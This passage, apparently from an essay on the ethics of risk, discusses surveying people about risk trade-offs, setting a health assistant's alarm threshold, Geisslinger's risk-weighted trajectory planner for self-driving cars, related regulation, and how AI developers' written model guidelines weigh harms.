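In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. The other study, which called the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B", found no significant effect. Participants later had to choose again from a new position. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept this principle even though it was now against their interests, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position from the start. Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice predicted that choice much better than their risk attitude did. But they gave these explanations after choosing,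 so some may have been justifying a decision made for another reason.

The participants were distributing a benefit and had only two principles to choose from. When the risks are deadly, the veil can also hide what a researcher wants to measure. Someone who thinks it wrong to condemn one known person might still choose policy C from behind the veil because, as for Harsanyi's observer, it gives them the best chance of surviving. Asking the question both with and without the veil would show how much this objection matters to them.

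### Should survey answers decide?

Even a perfect survey shows only what people want, and a majority can be prejudiced or selfish. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their evidence can inform a moral debate but not settle it. They also point out that developers who choose a moral theory themselves impose it on everyone who rejects it.

How much weight a company should give people's answers depends on the question. People know best how bad a wasted evening in hospital would be for them, so the company has good reason to rely on what they say about it. They have no similar authority over the risks other people should bear. A majority of users might vote for a threshold that makes strangers wait longer for treatment, and those strangers could reasonably object. On such questions, a survey can show which rules officials would have to defend, as Awad and colleagues intended with the Moral Machine.

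Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that answers about simplified cases may not apply to real ones. In Goodall's tunnel case, for example, people would have a car swerve into the wall to save three pedestrians, probably killing its passenger. A real car might be able to scrape along the wall instead, possibly injuring the passenger and one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil think that sacrificing the passenger would then go beyond what morality requires. They also describe a rescue robot that has little time to predict the results of its actions, and conclude that it should give less weight to moral theories based on consequences. This is less convincing, because the robot could keep the same values and treat its predictions as less certain. But the tunnel example is a good reason for surveys to describe the actual situation, including all the available options.

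### A protocol for the alarm threshold

The company whose health assistant advises people with headaches could combine these methods. It would first use medical data to work out the results of several thresholds. In this example with invented figures, a million users include 50 with a brain bleed:

| Setting | Bleeds missed | Needless hospital trips |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 20 | 10,000 |
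| Middle threshold | 10 | 29,990 |
| Low threshold | 5 | 69,985 |

The study could then proceed as follows:

1. Recruit separate samples of users, emergency patients who don't use the assistant, and hospital staff. Include some people who have had a bleed or a needless trip.
2. Explain what a trip costs, how long it takes, and that early treatment saves half of the people whose bleeds the assistant catches. Check that participants understand the table, and give some of them percentages instead of counts.
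3. Ask them to compare two settings at a time, starting with a random pair. If Nora prefers the middle threshold to both others, she considers a missed bleed at least 1,999 and at most 7,999 times as bad as a needless trip. She therefore wants an alarm threshold somewhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 8,000. Further settings can narrow this range.
4. Ask about other patients. One setting saves five more users than another but causes *d* deaths among patients who have to wait longer, with the same number of needless trips. Someone who switches when *d* is 2.5 gives a death among these patients twice the weight of a death among users.
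5. Ask about shared faults, for example by comparing two extra deaths every year with a 1 percent chance each year of an error that kills 200 people. Both have the same expected number of deaths.
6. Ask about fairness by keeping the deaths fixed and varying how many people share the risk, first with and then without a veil of ignorance.
7. Offer "undecided" with a choice of reasons throughout. Repeat some questions a week later with the options in a different order, then hold discussions and ask once more in private.
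8. Publish the range of acceptable thresholds for each group, along with the share of people who were undecided or changed their answers.

Before the survey starts, the company should decide which results would make it unusable. For example, if participants give the same answers when the number of missed bleeds is ten times as high, the company should not use those answers to derive a threshold.

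The groups will probably disagree. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) sorted people's preferences about a job-matching system into five clusters. Two gave relatively high priority to avoiding false alarms and low priority to avoiding misses, and two others did the opposite. Averaging such answers could produce a threshold that hardly anyone wants. If no threshold is acceptable to all the groups, someone accountable to the public has to choose one and explain why.

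### Where a plain dilemma still helps

Before measuring any trade-off, the company should find out whether people are willing to make it. It could ask whether the assistant may tell one user with a known bleed to stay at home so that the hospital has room for five other patients. If someone still says no when the number rises to 50 or 5,000, no exchange rate describes their view. They may be expressing an absolute limit, such as a ban on deceiving a patient for the benefit of others. A standard gamble cannot represent such a limit properly, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions assume that people will accept a risk of any outcome, however bad, if its probability is small enough.

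Dilemmas can also show which features the assistant should ignore. If two users have the same probability of a bleed but different incomes, people may say it would be wrong to prefer either, so the question must allow that answer.

The company then has to find out how far each limit extends. Someone who would never let the assistant send home a patient with a known bleed might still let it advise rest for a user with a 1 in 10,000 chance of having one. An assistant that accepted no such risk would have to send almost everyone with a headache to hospital. Researchers can repeat the dilemma with a 10 percent chance of a bleed, then 1 percent, then 0.01 percent, and see when people begin to consider the burden on everyone else.

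## How can a chosen trade-off of risks be built into a system?

A company that has decided how to weigh the risks to cyclists, drivers and pedestrians still has to turn that decision into rules that software can apply to people the car has just detected. The systems in the Google patents do this by adding up penalties. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a route planner that also accounts for how a risk is distributed. The code is in a public repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, so anyone can change the weights and repeat the tests.

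### How the planner chooses a route

The planner repeats four steps for as long as the car is driving:

1. It generates many possible routes for the next few seconds and estimates the risk each would impose on every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the routes into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for every route in the best level that contains any.
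4. The car starts along the cheapest of these routes, and the process begins again.

A person's risk on a route, *R*, is the probability of a collision, *p*, times the estimated harm, *H*. A neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go, and the planner calculates *p* from these predictions. The estimate of *H* depends mainly on how much a collision would change the person's speed. If road users A and B collide, the change for A is

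Δ*v*ₐ = *m*ᵦ / (*m*ₐ + *m*ᵦ) · √(*v*ₐ² + *v*ᵦ² − 2 · *v*ₐ · *v*ᵦ · cos *α*),

where *m* stands for mass, *v* for speed and *α* for the angle of the collision. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms including the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 47 kilometres per hour and the car's by about 3.

Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert this change into the probability that the crash causes at least a serious injury, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. They left out age and gender, and they deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But under their measure, two crashes with the same probability of serious injury count as equally bad, even if one is much more likely to kill.

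*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) illustrates the effect of the maximum acceptable risk with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtakes because staying behind would lose too much time. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, it stays behind the scooter.

This limit is weaker than a right not to be exposed to a larger risk, because if every available route exceeds it, the car still takes the one with the lowest risk cost, regardless of speed or comfort. The limit also applies to each planned route separately, so, like other thresholds, it doesn't cap the total risk from many manoeuvres.

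### The four terms of the risk cost

For valid routes, the planner adds up costs for risk, lost time and discomfort. The risk cost has four terms, three of which correspond to ideas from the ethics of risk: minimising expected harm, equalising people's chances, and maximin. If *n* road users are involved, including the car itself, the terms are:

- total risk, averaged over everyone: *J*_B = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*
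- inequality, the average difference between two people's risks: *J*_E = (the sum of |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over all pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2)
- the worst possible harm, however unlikely: *J*_M = (the largest *H*ᵢ)^*γ*
- responsibility: *J*_R = *r*₁*R*₁ + *r*₂*R*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*R*ₙ

The exponent *γ* is at least 1. It shrinks the third term, which would otherwise dwarf the others because it isn't multiplied by a small probability. In the last term, *r*ᵢ runs from 0 to just below 1 and measures how far a person is responsible for the danger. The complete formula is

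*J*_Risk = *w*_B · *J*_B + *w*_E · *J*_E + *w*_M · *J*_M − (*w*_B / *n*) · *J*_R,

where each *w* is a weight that someone has to choose.

This is the version in Geisslinger's dissertation. The preprint of December 2022 has −*w*_B · *J*_B as its last term, which would cancel the first one. It is evidently a misprint, because in a preprint from July of that year Geisslinger and colleagues had −*w*_B · *J*_R. But that formula has a problem too, since it divides total risk by the number of people but not the responsibility term. With three people, anyone whose *r* was above a third would count negatively in these two terms, and the car could lower its cost by putting that person in more danger. Dividing both terms by *n* prevents this. Together they then come to

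(*w*_B / *n*) · (the sum of (1 − *r*ᵢ) · *R*ᵢ over everyone),

so a responsible person's risk counts for less but never for less than nothing.

To determine responsibility, the planner works out the area each road user can physically and legally reach. If a collision could only happen outside a cyclist's area, for example because she ignored a red light, she is responsible for it. Drivers always carry a little responsibility because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues left the exact values to future research. They also concede that a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road differs morally from one running for his life, and that a car has too little information to capture every such difference.

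### What happens when the weights change

Suppose two routes are equally fast and comfortable, and only the first two terms have any weight. Each route affects three people.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.267% | 0.333% |
| Route 2 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0 |

A planner that considers only total risk takes route 1. Route 2 becomes cheaper when

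*w*_B · 0.3 < *w*_B · 0.267 + *w*_E · 0.333,

which is the case once *w*_E is more than a tenth of *w*_B. The company then accepts about 12 percent more total risk so that nobody has to bear 0.6 percent.

The score *p* + *k* · *p*², which the city could use to compare its three policies, gives a different result. If we treat these figures as risks of death, route 2 scores better only when *k* is above 90. Nora's *k* is only about 0.5, so route 1 scores better for her. If all the risks were a hundred times smaller, *k* would have to be above 9,000, while the planner would still switch at a tenth. As risks get smaller, their squares shrink much faster than they do, while the difference between two risks shrinks only in proportion. A company that measures people's concern for fairness using large risks therefore has to decide how that concern changes as the risks get smaller before it copies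 the result into a planner.

The equality term can also make someone worse off without benefiting anyone. Suppose one person has a risk of 0.1 percent and another 0.6 percent, and the car could instead expose both to 0.6 percent. The average risk would rise from 0.35 to 0.6 percent, but the difference would fall from 0.5 percentage points to zero. If *w*_E is more than half of *w*_B, these two terms favour the second option, which violates ex ante Pareto. Geisslinger recognises that equality alone can lead to absurd choices, and so combines it with other principles. But the combination prevents such choices only if the equality weight is low enough, and all the terms had equal weight in the planner's first simulation.

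### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which has no explicit term for risk. They ran all three in 2,000 traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. The selfish and ethical planners exposed the car to similar risks, but the highest risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower with the ethical planner. In the simulated crashes, however, these two planners caused similar harm to people outside the car.

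They presented the equal weights only as an example. They had not settled on any weights or on a maximum acceptable risk, and wrote that these should come from a social consensus among all road users. For his dissertation, Geisslinger asked people in an online survey to choose between pairs of risky options. The average weights of the 247 participants were 53.5 percent for total risk, 34.7 percent for the worst harm and 11.7 percent for equality. Four fifths of the participants were men and most were from Germany, so these averages hardly represent a social consensus. The weight for the worst harm is also difficult to transfer to the planner, because the planner reduces the worst harm, while the survey's example question fits a calculation that counts it in full.

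Geisslinger then repeated the simulation with these weights and with each term on its own. The table gives the total harm from all crashes, where one unit is roughly one expected serious injury. Pedestrians and cyclists are also included in the figures for everyone outside the car.

| Planner | The car itself | Everyone outside it | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
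| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner causes only slightly more than half as much harm as the standard one. Replacing the selfish planner with the survey-based planner reduces harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91. In exchange, harm to people in other vehicles rises by 1.07, about twice the increase of 0.51 for the self-driving car's passengers.

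The fairness terms made little difference. Compared with minimising total risk, using the survey weights reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.08 and increased total harm by 0.31. With so few crashes, both changes could easily be due to chance. Minimising only the worst possible harm was almost as bad as ignoring risk, as one would expect of a rule that disregards probabilities.

The scenarios are not a sample of ordinary traffic, and the other road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does, so neither study could test the responsibility term. The fixed paths also affect the results for the maximum acceptable risk. Total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 with a limit of 1 in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 with a stricter limit of 1 in a million. According to Geisslinger, this is because slowing down or stopping can cause a crash when the simulated traffic doesn't react.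 On a real road, the driver behind would usually brake.

### What public bodies ask for

Official rules limit which weights a company may choose but don't set them. In 2020, the fifth recommendation from experts advising the European Commission was that self-driving cars behave differently around vulnerable road users to correct existing inequalities in risk. Geisslinger reads the sixth, on how cars distribute risk, as a call for several shared ethical principles instead of one, and built his cost function accordingly. Neither recommendation specifies how much extra risk a driver should bear to protect a cyclist.

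The German ethics commission's second rule allows automated driving to be licensed only if it achieves a positive balance of risks, meaning that it causes less harm than human driving. If it does, the third rule allows the unavoidable risks that remain. Both rules concern total harm, so they would permit many different ways of distributing the risks among people.

In July 2021, Germany made some of the commission's ideas binding in a law on driverless cars in approved areas. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) explains that the law requires such a car to give human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable. If the car has to endanger one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. It must also be able to put itself in a "risk-minimised state" by stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.

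The law leaves open whether two terms of the planner's formula are allowed in such emergencies. It does not define personal characteristics, and Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether having broken a traffic rule might be one. If it is, the planner may not give a jaywalker's life less weight, as the responsibility term does. They also find it unclear whether the planner may factor in how many people the car would hit. They think the law plausibly follows the German Constitutional Court, which rejects offsetting one life against another. Geisslinger, by contrast, considers minimising total risk explicitly in line with the ethics commission. Both readings can be right if the court's objection applies only to choosing victims in an emergency, not to lowering everyone's risk in ordinary traffic. But the planner uses the same formula in both situations. Kriebitz and colleagues want public authorities,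 not companies, to settle the matter.

### When the total falls but some people are worse off

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that lowering total risk does not excuse shifting risk onto vulnerable people. In one of their examples, self-driving cars halve the number of road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote Goodall, who doubted that the public would accept a car that kills 1,000 fewer vehicle occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The groups they want to protect include road workers, people with disabilities, children, the elderly and people with darker skin.

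Totals can also hide the cause of an improvement. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars with 10 percent fewer deaths than the average car, entirely because they all have automatic emergency brakes. The same cars would be even safer with a human driver. A company that advertised the 10 percent figure would be concealing that its software drives worse than a human.

Much of their case depends on a prediction about what the public will tolerate, and the public could be wrong. The objection that keeping Goodall's car off the road would lead to 900 more expected deaths is persuasive only if the company has no third option. Usually it can change the settings and return some of the benefit to the people who lost out, and the question is then how many more people would die as a result.

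The fleet that overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year provides an example. Suppose human drivers making the same trips would have killed 25 cyclists and 15 drivers. The table compares these deaths with those expected from the fleet.

| | Cyclists | Oncoming drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Middle of the lane | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Further out | 10 | 20 | 30 |
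| Further out in half of all passes | 20 | 15 | 35 |

The European experts' first recommendation is that no category of road user should become less safe, even if total harm falls. This rules out both of the original settings. The cars could comply by moving out in half of all passes, but five more people would die than if they always moved out. The fifth recommendation supports always moving out, because cyclists are the more vulnerable group. Koopman and Widen might accept that, since they object most strongly when the extra risk falls on vulnerable people. The two recommendations can therefore conflict, and a company that wants to follow both must decide which takes priority.

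The company can't meet the first recommendation by adjusting the equality term alone, because that term compares the people around one car at one moment. Whether cyclists as a group are worse off than they were with human drivers depends on millions of trips. The company would need a separate limit for each group, accident records to check it against, and a procedure for changing the weights when a group exceeds its limit. Deaths are too rare for a quick check. Koopman and Widen put the American average at one death per 74 million miles, and when they wrote, robotaxi companies were each reporting only about one to three million miles.

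### Written guidance for language models

Developers of language models can't list every possible reply and rate the harm of each, so they describe in words how the model should weigh harms and benefits. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should explain what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if they ask for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

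Anthropic's reason is that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". This is the designer's perspective that Thoma describes, applied to conversation. The best response overall may therefore be wrong for some of the people who receive it. According to Anthropic, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Claude may help with other tasks even if most users have bad intentions, because those users could do little harm or the rest would benefit greatly.

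A simple calculation shows how far apart these two figures are. Suppose a share *q* of users would misuse a reply, each doing harm *h*, while every other user gains a benefit *b*. The reply does more harm than good if

*q* · *h* > (1 − *q*) · *b*.

If one user in 1,000 would cause harm, refusing is right when that harm is more than 999 times the benefit to each of the other users, and if one in a million would, the harm has to be more than 999,999 times that benefit. Anthropic leaves it to Claude to judge which tasks fall into which category.

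The constitution also lists considerations that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves, including its probability, severity and reversibility, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. A planner or a survey would have to quantify largely the same considerations, but the constitution doesn't assign them weights. For instance, Anthropic considers widespread harms generally worse than contained ones. Ruth and Karl would both agree, although they disagree about how much worse two deaths are than one.

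OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar purpose. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI says that its models carry risks, like any system that deals with hundreds of millions of people, and presents parts of the document as rules for minimising those risks. OpenAI also wants to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, and it adds defaults that should help in many cases but will not suit everyone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe changes to the August 2026 version that mainly concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do. Aims such as minimising harm and respecting autonomy do not determine how many needless hospital trips are acceptable to catch one more brain bleed.

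Anthropic's exercise doesn't settle this either. In the headache example, 50 in a million users have a bleed, so a group of 1,000 contains on average 0.05 people with one. A model that pictured 1,000 typical users would probably picture nobody in danger and advise them all to rest. It would have to imagine a million users, and it would still need to know how much worse a missed bleed is than a wasted evening. Anthropic warns Claude against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, which is a reason not to send everyone to hospital, but it doesn't specify how likely a bleed must be before Claude should send someone.

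Anthropic deliberately left out the numbers because it wants Claude to use judgement in situations nobody foresaw, and a fixed ratio for every kind of harm would often be wrong. But a health assistant gets the same question so often that a company can reasonably settle the answer in advance. The constitution allows for more specific guidelines, and one of Anthropic's examples is where to draw the line on medical advice when Claude is too cautious. A company could write a guideline for its own assistant to recommend the hospital whenever the risk of a bleed is above 1 in 5,000, which is within the range Nora would accept.

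The company would then have to test whether the assistant follows the guideline. It could describe patients whose risk is known from medical records, gradually make the symptoms more alarming, and note when the advice changes. If the assistant overestimates the danger tenfold, it will send people to hospital when their true risk is 1 in 50,000, even though it applies the threshold correctly to its own estimate. The company should then correct the estimate and leave the threshold alone, because people chose the threshold.
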